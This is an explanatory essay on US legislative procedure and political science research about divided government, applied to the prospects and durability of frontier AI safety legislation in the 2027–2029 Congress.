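# Divided government and the prospects for durable AI safety legislation in the United States

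## Divided government and the rules for passing federal law

Democrats won control of both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026, but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until 20 January 2029. For the last two years of his term, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, and Trump will be able to veto them. Political scientists call this kind of split divided government. It affects the regulation of artificial intelligence because a national law that binds the developers of the most capable models (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) has to get through Congress and then past the president.

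The Senate count is final, and Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats, including those of Angus King and Bernie Sanders, two independents who sit with the party. In the House, Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, counted 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans on 4 December, with Louisiana due to fill the last two of the 435 seats in runoffs on 12 December. The new Congress, the 120th, convenes on 3 January 2027 unless Congress picks another day by law.

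The Democratic majority of 56 is large by recent standards, but 18 of its senators represent states that Trump carried in 2024, according to *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik, 2026). No Republican will represent a state that Kamala Harris carried, and only three Republican seats are in states that Trump won by less than ten points. Judging by home-state voters alone, more Democrats than Republicans have a reason to compromise, which is a problem for a majority that needs Republican votes.

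### How common divided government is

Government is divided when the president's party lacks a majority in one or both chambers of Congress, and the two situations work differently. In an intermediate case, the president's party controls both chambers, so government is formally unified, but the party has fewer than the 60 senators it needs to end debate on most bills.

For the Pew Research Center's *Single-party control in Washington is common*, researchers classified each two-year Congress by which party led each chamber at its start. The same method, applied to the 23 Congresses from January 1981 to the one now ending, gives these counts:

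| Position of the president's party | Congresses | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks one chamber | 8 | 1981–87, 2001–03, 2011–15, 2019–21, 2023–25 |
| Lacks both chambers | 8 | 1987–93, 1995–2001, 2007–09, 2015–17 |
| Controls both | 7 | 1993–95, 2003–07, 2009–11, 2017–19, 2021–23, 2025–27 |

So government was divided about 70 percent of the time. The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, an essay written during Joe Biden's presidency, gives a similar figure of three-quarters since 1980. The entry for 2001–03 is debatable because control of the Senate changed hands three times. The count of seven unified Congresses also overstates the power of the president's party, which had 60 senators only in 2009–11, and then for a matter of months.

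Where a contested bill stalls depends on which chambers the president's party controls. When it holds one chamber, its leaders there can decline to schedule bills the president dislikes, and few such bills reach the White House. When the opposition holds both, it controls the agenda throughout, and the main obstacles are the Senate minority and the veto. George H. W. Bush faced Democratic majorities in both chambers for his whole term, from 1989 to 1993, and vetoed 44 bills. Congress overrode him once, in October 1992, on a bill that let regulators control cable television prices again. That is some encouragement for anyone hoping to regulate AI over a president's objections, but one override in 44 vetoes is a low rate.

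Even under unified government, the majority party usually cannot pass laws alone. Republicans began 2025 with the presidency, the House and 53 senators, but still needed Democratic votes for most legislation. According to the Miller Center, more than 90 percent of the laws enacted since 2012 had the support of at least a tenth of the minority party's members.

### One bill, from committee to override

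After a member introduces a bill requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a federal agency, the chamber refers it to a committee, most likely Energy and Commerce in the House or Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold hearings and whether to call a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Democrats will hold the chairs from January, so a Democratic AI bill should not stall in committee for partisan reasons, though a chair may have other priorities or another committee may claim the subject. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that advises Congress, cautions in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence.

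The House passes bills by simple majority. The Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, normally proposes the terms of debate, including which amendments members may offer. A united majority can then pass a bill without any votes from the other party. With 260 seats, Democrats could pass a bill even if forty of their own members voted against it.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where the rules place few limits on debate. Opponents can use that freedom to keep a bill from ever coming to a vote, which is called a filibuster (Heitshusen and Beth 2017, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*). To end one, sixteen senators sign a motion for cloture, the Senate normally votes on the motion on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote in favor. Opponents can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to take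 the bill up and then on the bill itself, according to an earlier edition of the same report, *Filibusters and Cloture in the US Senate* (2014). They don't have to stand and talk for hours, because they can simply vote against cloture.

Final passage takes only a simple majority, so a senator can help a bill over the 60-vote threshold and then vote against it. The 56 Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60, and more if any Democrats disagree.

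Both chambers must also pass identical text. If the Senate changes the House's bill, the two chambers either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the House Floor*. Our incident-reporting bill could lose its penalties or deadline at this point, and either chamber could still reject the result.

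The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it by returning it to Congress with his objections. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case the bill fails (a pocket veto). Congress can override an ordinary veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass the bill again, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats are 11 votes short in the Senate, as Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) notes, and about 30 short in the House.

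A bill the president will accept needs 60 votes in the Senate and 218 in the House, while a bill he will not accept needs 67 and 290. That gap gives him a great deal of influence over a bill's text long before it reaches his desk, and he rarely has to use the veto to benefit from it.

### Ways past the sixty votes

Members of Congress often attach other measures to "must-pass" bills, which are so hard to reject that they can carry those measures into law. The main ones are the annual laws that fund the government and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) reported that both were on Congress's list for the weeks after the election. A president cannot veto part of a bill, so if the defense act contains an AI provision, he must accept or reject both. Senators who would filibuster the provision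 on its own face the same choice.

Attaching a provision to a larger bill, such as the annual defense act, does not ensure that it becomes law. Senior members of both parties negotiate the final text and tend to drop anything that might sink the whole bill, so a provision usually gets in only when both sides can tolerate it. The president can also veto the bill. Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020, partly because Congress had not repealed a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto, the only time it did so in his first term.

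Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote threshold. Under a 1974 law, Congress can adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit. The Senate may debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so it doesn't need a cloture vote to end debate. Republicans passed the 2017 tax cuts this way, and Democrats passed the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law, in 2021.

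Budget reconciliation suits regulation badly because of the Byrd rule. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and the Senate needs 60 votes to waive a valid objection. In an AI safety law, fines for failing to report an incident might raise a little money, but the revenue would be incidental to the law's purpose. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these objections, concluded that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify, even though congressional budget analysts expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. Congress could probably use reconciliation to fund a federal office that tests AI models or to tax computing power, but probably not to impose safety requirements on developers. The president can also veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

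Democrats could also change the Senate's rules, which takes a simple majority. Vice President JD Vance would break a tie against them, so they need 51 votes and can spare five. Independent Voter News notes that at least four members of the caucus (John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and King) have publicly opposed abolishing the filibuster. Narrower reforms, such as requiring opponents to hold the floor and speak, seem to have wider support. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a party already divided on the question. Even full abolition would do little for an AI bill that Trump opposes, because he could still veto it until January 2029.

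### What a frontier AI law could require

Frontier AI oversight means placing legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. These duties could range from paperwork requirements to something like the approval process for new drugs, and how hard a bill is to pass depends heavily on which duties it contains.

Disclosure laws are at the weak end of AI safety legislation. They require each developer to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The government can punish a company that publishes nothing or lies, but the company still decides what the framework contains. Incident reporting laws require somewhat more, because developers must tell an agency about specific failures, such as the theft of a model, within a fixed number of days. Officials learn about failures they would otherwise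 have missed, but only after they happen.

In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Audits are only as demanding as the framework, so some proposals also require testing, in which an agency or a laboratory it approves examines a model against a public standard, perhaps for its usefulness in making biological weapons. The strongest proposals let the government act on the results by delaying a release, attaching conditions, or ordering a company to withdraw a model already in use.

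A strict duty has little effect if companies don't have to obey it. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes external audits and board oversight. On paper, that puts it around the middle of this range. But Franzen (2026) observes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord relies on corporate commitments and creates no statutory regulator. A modest disclosure law with penalties would bind companies more firmly than the accord does.

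The stronger duties also cost more to enforce. A few lawyers could enforce a publication requirement, but an agency that decides whether a model may go on sale needs people who can evaluate it and money from Congress every year to pay them.

### Three routes, two questions

Binding AI safety rules could pass under divided government in three main ways. Members of both parties could agree on a federal statute, with enough Republicans for cloture and either Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority. States could pass their own laws, which need only the state's legislature and, ordinarily, its governor, and which could affect the biggest developers because they sell nationwide. Or a disaster could lead Congress to pass within weeks what it had refused to pass for years.

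The route most likely to produce a law may well differ from the one most likely to produce a law that still has an effect five or ten years later. Passing a law takes one coalition at one moment, but its durability, meaning how long it keeps its original terms and its effect, depends on later Congresses, later presidents, the courts and the agency in charge.

The procedures that make a federal law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, because a repeal bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. This is the best argument for using scarce votes to pass a federal statute, even a weak one. But opponents can often make a law ineffective without repealing it. They can refuse to fund it, or let it lapse under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. A president can appoint officials who decline to enforce it. State laws face a different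 risk because Congress can displace them with a federal law, a power called preemption.

An AI statute passed in 2027 would face this problem immediately. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments, and it would be responsible for carrying out the law until January 2029. A president who signed such a law to get a defense bill through would have little reason to enforce it vigorously.

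## How divided government changes the number and form of major laws

For much of the twentieth century, political scientists believed that Congress could get little done under divided government. They reasoned that political parties were the only organizations with members in the House, the Senate and the White House, so a party that controlled all three could act as a bridge between them. When control was split, each party had a motive to make the other fail. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones 2001) calls this belief the divided government hypothesis.

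The scholars who first held this view had seen little divided government. Binder (2015), in *The Dysfunctional Congress*, finds that government was divided 14 percent of the time from 1897 to 1954 and two-thirds of the time from 1955 to 1990. The scholars' examples of productive Congresses, such as those that passed Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and Lyndon Johnson's Great Society, came from periods of unified government. They had few Congresses from periods of divided government to compare these with, but by the late 1980s there were many.

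### Counting the laws that passed

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, tested the hypothesis in *Divided We Govern* (1991) by listing the important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1990 and counting how many came from each two-year Congress. He built the list in two "sweeps." In Sweep One he identified laws that people considered important at the time, using journalists' reviews of each session, such as the *New York Times*'s end-of-year summaries. In Sweep Two he identified laws that specialists in each policy area rated highly in later work. Scholars call the laws on such lists landmark laws.

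Mayhew found that unified governments did not pass significantly more major laws than divided ones. He pointed to other influences on lawmaking. Members of Congress want to be re-elected whoever is president, so they always have some reason to pass laws they can take credit for. The number of major laws also rises and falls with public demand for government action and with how far a president is into his term. And some issues divide legislators along lines other than party.

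Mayhew has extended his list of major laws, first to 2012 and later with a *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*. In *Partisan Balance* (2011), he qualified his original result, finding that a president's own proposals have a better chance of passing under unified government. This qualification matters less for AI regulation in 2027, because its main sponsors will be in Congress rather than the White House.

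*Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues 2000) showed that Mayhew's data were not stationary, meaning that their average level shifted over time. The frequency of divided government shifted over the same decades, so a simple comparison of averages can confuse the effect of divided government with other changes over time. After correcting for this, the paper analyzed Mayhew's two sets of laws separately. Under divided government, there were about 30 percent fewer laws that contemporaries saw as landmarks, but significantly more that only later specialists picked out. Mayhew had combined the two sets, which hid these opposite patterns.

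One study sorted all 17,663 public laws from 1945 to 1994 into four levels of importance. Divided government had no substantive effect on laws that were important but not landmark, and Congress passed a larger number of trivial laws when government was divided.

Howell and colleagues consider contemporary judgment the better guide to the politics of lawmaking, and they are probably right. For anyone who mainly cares whether useful laws pass, the increase in retrospective landmarks is at least as interesting. Journalists overlooked these laws, and a low profile may help a bill when the parties are fighting. An incident-reporting duty for AI developers could pass this way, deep inside a defense bill. But the increase might have another explanation, such as which policy areas later specialists happened to write about.

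*Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer, 2017) covers significant acts of Congress from 1789 to 2010. Congress passed one more significant act per term under unified control than under divided control in the nineteenth century, and four more in the twentieth. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019), Schneer put the average difference over the whole period at about three acts and said that the total number of laws hardly differed between unified and divided control.

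Divided government affects the number of major laws passed, but it explains little of why some Congresses pass so many more than others. The number peaked between about 1927 and 1966 and has fallen since, regardless of which party held the presidency or Congress. Who was president explained more of the variation than party control did. For example, Richard Nixon achieved far more with a Democratic Congress in 1969 than William McKinley did with a Republican one in 1897.

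Ansolabehere and colleagues found little sign of the surge of laws one would expect if bills piled up during a long period of divided government and passed once unified government returned. Supporters of AI regulation who would rather wait for a friendlier president in 2029 therefore can't count on a backlog of bills passing then.

Schneer conceded that the choice of which laws count as significant is ultimately arbitrary. Congress also now combines many subjects in single enormous bills, so one law today may cover what once took several.

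### Counting the issues that went nowhere

A low count of laws can mean that Congress was deadlocked or that there was little demand for legislation. The political scientist Sarah Binder therefore measured failure directly. She listed every policy issue raised in the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times* during each Congress, and used the number of editorials on each issue to identify the most prominent ones. She then checked news coverage and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president had acted on them. Her gridlock score is the percentage of prominent issues still unresolved when the Congress ended. If Congress and the president had acted on 15 of 40 prominent issues, the score would be 62.5.

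Binder's deadlock score was 71 percent in the Congress of 2011–12, when Republicans held only the House. It was about the same in 1999–2000, when Bill Clinton faced Republican majorities in both chambers, and almost 30 points lower in the unified Congress of 2009–10. In the data from 1947 to 2000, deadlock was more frequent under divided government. But when Binder added the years to 2012, party control had only a limited effect, mainly because unified governments were often deadlocked too. Polarization, meaning the ideological distance between the parties, still predicted deadlock, as did disagreement between the House and the Senate.

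That last finding is mildly encouraging for 2027, when one party will control both chambers. *The Bicameral Roots of Congressional Deadlock* (2020) distinguishes a Congress controlled by the opposition party from one with split chambers. It argues that polarization reduces Congress's output only under a particular pattern of divided government, and traces deadlock to the relationship between the chambers.

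Binder's measure takes its agenda from the editors of one newspaper, and Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, notes the objection that their choices may depend on how divided and polarized Congress is. Binder also acknowledges that her standard for success is generous. She counted a two-year highway bill in 2012 as a success, although Congress traditionally passed six-year bills and was deadlocked over highway funding again by 2014.

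State budgets offer a cleaner test because every state needs one by a known date. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patricia Kirkland described her study with Justin Phillips of budgets from 1968 to 2010, about 19 percent of which were late. To isolate the effect of party control, they compared states where a small shift in votes would have switched the government between unified and divided. Divided government made late budgets more likely, but it made no difference in states where the government shuts down without a budget.

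When the consequences of inaction are serious enough, politicians from opposing parties reach agreement about as reliably as politicians from the same party. Congress has no deadline for regulating AI, and failing to regulate it would not shut down the government. That is an argument for attaching an AI provision to a must-pass bill.

### Why party control can matter so little

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers an explanation for these small effects, and David Brady and Craig Volden published a similar theory at about the same time. Krehbiel's model leaves out parties and treats each legislator as an individual with a preferred policy. The outcome depends on the pivotal voters, the few legislators whose votes a bill needs to become law.

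We can score every possible federal policy on frontier AI from 0 to 10. At 0, developers have no federal duties, and at 10, they need a government license for every release. Suppose each senator has a favorite score and votes for a bill if it is closer to that score than existing policy is. We then line up the 100 senators from the strictest to the most lenient, and assume the House is arranged in the same way.

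A bill that tightens the rules needs the 60th senator in the line to end a filibuster. If the president vetoes it, it needs the 67th as well. A bill that loosens the rules collects its 60 votes from the lenient end, so it needs the 41st senator. Suppose these are the favorite scores:

- president: 1
- 67th senator: 3
- 60th senator: 4
- median senator, in the middle of the line: 6
- 41st senator: 7

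If existing policy is at 5, the majority would like to move it to 6, but the 60th senator prefers 5 to 6, so a filibuster succeeds. Opponents would like to move it to 4, but the 41st senator prefers 5 to 4, so that bill fails too. Krehbiel calls the range from 3 to 7 the gridlock interval. When existing policy lies anywhere between those points, no bill to change it passes, even if most senators want a change.

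Outside the interval, policy can move. If existing policy is at 2, the 67th senator (who favors 3) will support any bill scoring between 2 and 4. The majority can therefore write a bill just short of 4 and override the president's veto. The further existing policy lies from what the pivotal voters want, the more room the majority has:

| Existing policy | New policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 6 |
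| 1 | just under 5 |
| 2 | just under 4 |
| 3 to 7 | no change |
| 8 | just over 6 |

The model fits Mayhew's result because the table contains no parties. A unified government with 53 senators faces a filibuster just as a divided one does. Binder's examples are Clinton's 1993 stimulus bill and George W. Bush's 2005 plan to privatize part of Social Security, both of which failed while the president's party controlled Congress. Under divided government, the veto widens the gridlock interval somewhat, by an amount that depends on the distance between the 60th senator and the 67th.

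Existing federal law on frontier AI is close to 0 on a scale of strictness where 0 means no binding rules, so a new law should be possible if the pivotal senators want any binding rules at all. If all 56 Democrats support a bill, the 60th senator is the fourth most willing Republican and the 67th is the eleventh. If the eleventh Republican favors 3, Congress can pass a strong law over Trump's veto. If that senator favors 0.5, Congress can override a veto only for a bill below 1. Supporters would then do better to seek the president's signature, since a president who favors 1 would sign anything up to 2.

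Voluntary commitments can also weaken or block a law. The White House accord has no legal force, but senators who think it works will place existing policy above 0. In the example, moving existing policy from 0 to 2 lowers the strictest law that could survive a veto from about 6 to about 4. If senators place the accord at 3, nothing passes. Companies that sign such commitments may be aware of this effect.

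The model makes the strong assumptions that all policy lies on one line and that legislators vote for whatever they sincerely prefer. In practice a senator may oppose an acceptable bill to deny the other party a victory. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins developed a rival theory in which the majority's leaders keep bills that their party dislikes off the floor. When other researchers fitted several of these models to Senate votes on judges, the one that fit best combined the two theories by giving blocking power to both the 60th senator and the median member of the majority party. For AI this suggests that Democratic leaders can prevent votes on bills that weaken oversight, but controlling the schedule won't get them the last four votes for a bill that strengthens it.

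### What the bipartisan record leaves out

Most laws pass with votes from both parties, as we would expect if most need pivotal voters from the other party. *Non-Party Government* (Curry and Lee 2019) examines recorded votes on bills that became law from 1973 to 2016. In each of those Congresses, more than 71 percent of the House minority voted for the new laws on average. Minority support for landmark laws was lower but still averaged 66 percent, and it fell below half only in 1993–94 and 2009–10, both times under unified Democratic government.

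The House majority could have passed only 60 percent of landmark laws with its own members' votes. Enacted laws stayed about as bipartisan as before, even though polarization increased greatly over these decades. Divided government made only a modest difference, mainly in the Senate, where Curry and Lee's model predicts that most minority-party senators would oppose a new law 9 percent of the time under divided government and 15 percent under unified government.

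More recent figures look similar, although they depend on how minority support is defined. According to the Miller Center, 64 percent of the important laws enacted in the decade after 2012 had the votes of most minority-party members. The Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government* reports such support for 90 percent of landmark laws since 2010, but it counts a law if most of the minority supported it in either chamber.

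These percentages describe only the bills that passed, so they do not measure a typical bill's chances of passing. If members introduced twenty AI bills, eighteen with support from one party and two with support from both, and only those two passed, all enacted AI legislation would be bipartisan even though most AI bills had failed. The votes also do not show how much sponsors weakened a bill to attract the other party.

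The figures also miss bills that are never written. *Governing through gridlock* compares bills introduced by state legislators over 117 years and finds that legislators turn to less contentious proposals under divided government. Large packages also inflate the figures, because a senator who votes for the annual defense act counts as a supporter of any AI provision in it, even one the senator would have opposed on its own.

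Curry and Lee also compiled 254 goals that majority parties set themselves between 1985 and 2016, using leaders' opening speeches, the low bill numbers reserved for leadership priorities, and press coverage. The majority got nothing on 49 percent of the goals, most of what it wanted on 20 percent, and a compromise on the rest. If Democratic leaders make AI oversight one of their priorities in January, those are reasonable starting odds, and they imply that any law that passes will probably be a compromise. The odds may slightly overstate the chance of success, since majority parties have failed more often in recent Congresses than in the 1980s.

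### What 30 percent fewer landmark laws means

Since 1973 Congress has passed an average of 11.7 important laws per two-year term, by the Miller Center's count. That average includes both unified and divided Congresses. If two-thirds of them were divided and divided government passed 30 percent fewer laws, the average implies about 15 laws per term under unified government and between 10 and 11 under divided government. A rougher calculation applies the 30 percent cut to 12 laws, which leaves 8.4. That drop of three to four laws is close to what Ansolabehere and colleagues found for the twentieth century, but 12 is too low a starting point for unified government because the average includes divided Congresses.

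The differences among divided Congresses are much larger than that. The highest total was 22 major laws, in 1973–74, and the lowest was 6, in 1999–2000. The opposition controlled both chambers each time, as it will from January, so knowing that government was divided would not have been enough to predict either total. The 1973–74 Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which Nixon signed, and the War Powers Resolution, which it enacted over his veto.

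The 30 percent figure is even less informative about a single subject. If a landmark AI law had a 20 percent chance under unified government, an even cut of 30 percent would reduce that to 14 percent. But there is no reason to think the cut is even across subjects. Suppose the parties disagree on the subjects of six of the twelve laws, and divided government blocks 60 percent of those six and none of the others. Then 8.4 laws would still pass, and the overall cut would still be 30 percent. But the AI law's chance would fall to 8 percent if AI were a partisan subject and stay at 20 percent if it were not. For AI, it is therefore more useful to know whether the subject has become partisan, which counts of laws don't show.

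The effect of divided government also depends on the size of the law. Howell and colleagues found that fewer landmark laws pass under divided government, but they found no substantive effect on other important laws. A licensing system for frontier models would be a landmark, while a requirement to publish safety frameworks or report incidents might be important without being one. The study's data end in 1994, though, when the parties were much closer together than they are now.

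### How the laws themselves change

Counting each law as one also hides a change in what laws contain. Researchers working with Sean Farhang, a political scientist at Berkeley, read the 217 laws on Mayhew's 1947 to 2008 list that regulate conduct and counted each separate requirement or prohibition. After about 1970, Congress passed fewer such laws, but they were longer and contained more of these commands. By Farhang's estimate, the number of commands per Congress rose from 159 in 1969 to 258 in 2008. Polarization was rising over the same period and divided government had become common, so the trend alone cannot show which, if either, was responsible.

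There is better evidence that divided government affects how much discretion Congress gives the agencies that carry out its laws. An agency's leaders answer to the president, so a Congress that distrusts the president has reason to leave them less choice. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less discretion under divided government. They measured discretion by the formal limits a law places on an agency, such as deadlines, duties to report to or consult others, and caps on how much money it may allocate to an activity.

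Congress can also settle more of the policy in the law itself. John Huber and Charles Shipan found that state legislatures write longer, more detailed laws when they face a governor of the other party. A 1949 federal labor law uses six lines to require overtime pay at one and a half times a worker's "regular rate." It uses another 144 to define that rate and list the exemptions, leaving none of these decisions to officials.

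An AI law could do the same by defining in the text which models it covers, what counts as an incident and how many hours a company has to report one. Trump's appointees could not then remove the duty by redefining those terms. But AI changes quickly, and only Congress could update a definition of covered models based on today's computing power or costs, so the law might become outdated sooner.

Another approach is to choose who enforces the law. David Lewis found that agencies created under divided government are more likely to have some insulation from the president, through required qualifications for their leaders, fixed terms or a place outside the cabinet departments. Congress can also divide enforcement among several agencies. Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, argue that it does this deliberately, to keep more control over how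 officials carry out a law.

Farhang and Yaver tested whether divided government produces more fragmented laws. They built an index from three counts for each law passed between 1947 and 2008: how many named officials or bodies had power to carry it out, how many federal agencies shared that power, and how often two or more of them had the same job under the same provision. Laws passed under divided government were clearly more fragmented, even with controls for other factors.

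Fragmentation makes it harder for a president to change course, because several agencies have to move together. Suppose an AI incident law assigned reports to the Commerce Department, investigations to the Federal Trade Commission and security matters to the Department of Homeland Security. A White House would have to stop all three to abandon the law. It would also have to coordinate them to enforce the law vigorously, and the agencies might duplicate each other's work or leave it to one another. Farhang thinks the net effect on policy is probably impossible to measure. Because few people in government can evaluate an advanced AI model, splitting them up seems likely to do serious harm.

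Congress's remaining option is to bypass the president by letting private parties sue companies that break the law. It can encourage these suits by allowing successful plaintiffs to recover damages and lawyers' fees. Presidents have little influence over private plaintiffs or federal judges. Farhang found that Congress relied on this method much more when its views were further from the president's. In significant regulatory laws from the 2003 to 2008 Congresses, private parties could sue to enforce 30 percent of the commands. These suits usually supplement agency enforcement, since in 87 percent of cases an agency also had power over the same command.

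Private lawsuits limit a reluctant agency more than an active one, because plaintiffs can take over when officials stop enforcing a rule, while an agency that wants to enforce it gains help. This is a considerable attraction for an AI statute that Trump's appointees would administer. But judges know less about the subject than agency specialists, and Congress has less control over judges once the law has passed. Farhang found that Congress compensates by writing more detailed rules when it relies on lawsuits.

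Private lawsuits also suit some duties better than others. Someone harmed by a discriminatory employer knows it and has a claim. It is less clear who could sue an AI developer for failing to report an incident that nobody outside the company knew about. A right to sue might work better for whistleblowers, or for people harmed in an accident that a required test would have caught.

Farhang and Stephen Burbank, a legal scholar, studied bills introduced from 1989 to 2018 that let people sue and recover their legal fees if they won. By 2015–18 Republicans in Congress supported such bills about as often as Democrats did, but mostly on subjects such as abortion, guns, immigration, taxes and religion. They remained far more likely than Democrats to oppose private lawsuits as a way of regulating business. A right to sue AI companies would let private plaintiffs enforce the law if a president declined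 to, but the Republicans whose votes were needed for cloture would probably make its removal one of their first requests.

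## What makes a law last

Private lawsuits and several enforcing agencies might keep an AI law working under an unsympathetic president, but they can't stop a later Congress from rewriting or repealing it. Research is less encouraging than many politicians are about whether divided government helps prevent this. The politicians reason that a law that needed votes from both parties should have defenders in both. Scholars disagree partly because they measure different things when they study how long laws last.

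### Six ways a law can fail to last

Congress can amend a law to remove an essential provision while leaving most of the text alone. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, required most Americans to have insurance or pay a penalty. Ragusa recounts in *Undoing Past Policies* (2025) that Republicans failed to repeal the act in 2017 but cut the penalty to $0, which left the requirement in the statute with no penalty to enforce it.

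Congress can also repeal a law outright, as it did in the 1990s with the national speed limit and Glass-Steagall, the Depression-era rules that separated commercial and investment banking.

Other laws end because Congress does nothing. In 1994 it banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons and included a ten-year sunset clause, so the ban ended in September 2004 without a vote. A law can also stay on the books after it loses its funding. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the office closed, but Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it.

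Officials may choose not to enforce a law. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, mention the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny people the vote because of their race and which went unenforced for generations. More recently, in April 2024, the Senate voted 79 to 18 for a foreign aid package that included a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump took office three days later, told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while his administration arranged a sale.

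Finally, courts can strike a law down. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out the formula in the Voting Rights Act that determined which states needed federal approval to change their election rules. The Senate had voted 98 to 0 to renew the formula seven years earlier.

Only amendment and repeal require Congress to pass anything, so the 60-vote threshold offers no protection against the rest. The TikTok and voting rights laws both had far more than 60 votes. (Executive orders are weaker than any of these laws, since a new president can revoke one with a signature.)

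### The argument from compromise

The usual case for the durability of laws made under divided government has three premises:

1. Divided government forces the parties to compromise.
2. A compromise gives both parties a stake in the law.
3. A law in which both parties have a stake lasts longer.

Democratic senators used parts of this argument in 2009 while deciding how hard to look for Republican votes on health care. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan collected their remarks and tested them against the research in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* Max Baucus, who led the Senate's negotiations, thought a health law passed through budget reconciliation would not survive.

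Divided government seems to produce compromise, but so does unified government, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes either way. Curry and Lee found that only 19 percent of landmark laws between 1973 and 2016 passed the Senate over the opposition of most of the minority party. None did in the Congresses of 2007–08, 2011–12 and 2015–16, all of them divided. But the overall effect of divided government was modest, and in the House the unified Congresses of 2003 to 2006 looked much like the divided ones around them. An AI law passed in 2029 under unified government would probably be a compromise too, unless the majority party had 60 senators or could use reconciliation.

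It is harder to test whether a compromise gives both parties a stake in a law. Nyhan points out that people who claim this could mean that a law with broad support survives because opponents need more votes to change it, or that the concessions that won the other party's votes leave that party with less to complain about. If the votes matter, supporters should gather as many as possible, but if the concessions matter, they have to give up some of what the law was for and decide whether making it last longer is worth the loss.

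A party can also gain a stake in a law it opposed. The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs describe how a policy can become harder to repeal by strengthening its political allies, even without a formal barrier. Social Security is the standard example, since tens of millions of people receive its payments and vote accordingly. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, passed with no Republican votes. Yet in 2024, Ragusa notes, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely," because companies in their districts were receiving them.

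Ragusa expected the Inflation Reduction Act to be hard to repeal, and Republicans did not repeal it, but in July 2025 they used reconciliation to end or shorten many of its clean energy tax credits. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes computer chip factories, passed the same summer as the Inflation Reduction Act with the votes of 17 Republican senators. The 2025 law increased its tax credit. The comparison fits the idea that bipartisan laws last, but it covers only two laws, and Republicans had other reasons to prefer chip factories to wind farms.

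A frontier AI law would have trouble building organized support against repeal. A subsidy gives a few companies a large benefit and spreads the cost across all taxpayers, so those companies have a strong reason to fight repeal. With safety rules, a handful of developers pay the cost, and the public is protected from accidents it may never know were prevented. The most likely defenders are companies that benefit from the rules, such as auditing firms and perhaps large developers that have already paid to comply and want their smaller rivals to do the same.

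### Amended sooner, repealed less often

Evidence about amendments is the strongest challenge to the claim that compromise makes laws last. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) followed significant federal laws after enactment to see which were later amended. Laws were more likely to be amended if they were made under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Maltzman and Shipan think that a strong, unified coalition can write a coherent policy and protect it from later change, while a mixed coalition strikes a bargain that later Congresses soon change.

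Baucus believed nearly the opposite. Complexity may be part of the explanation. Shaffer (2021) examined nearly all federal laws passed from 1990 to 2014 and found that important laws made under divided government had more complicated arrangements for carrying them out, although the relationship depended on other conditions. According to Nyhan, Maltzman and Shipan also found that longer laws were more likely to be amended. If complexity is part of the reason, the detail that protects an AI statute from Trump's appointees would also give later Congresses more to revise.

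Maltzman repeated the main result, that Congress amends laws passed under divided government sooner than those passed under unified government, in a report to the National Science Foundation published by Grantome. The report comes from a continuation of the same research, so it is not independent confirmation.

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, reached a different conclusion in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010). He studied landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and found that those passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed.

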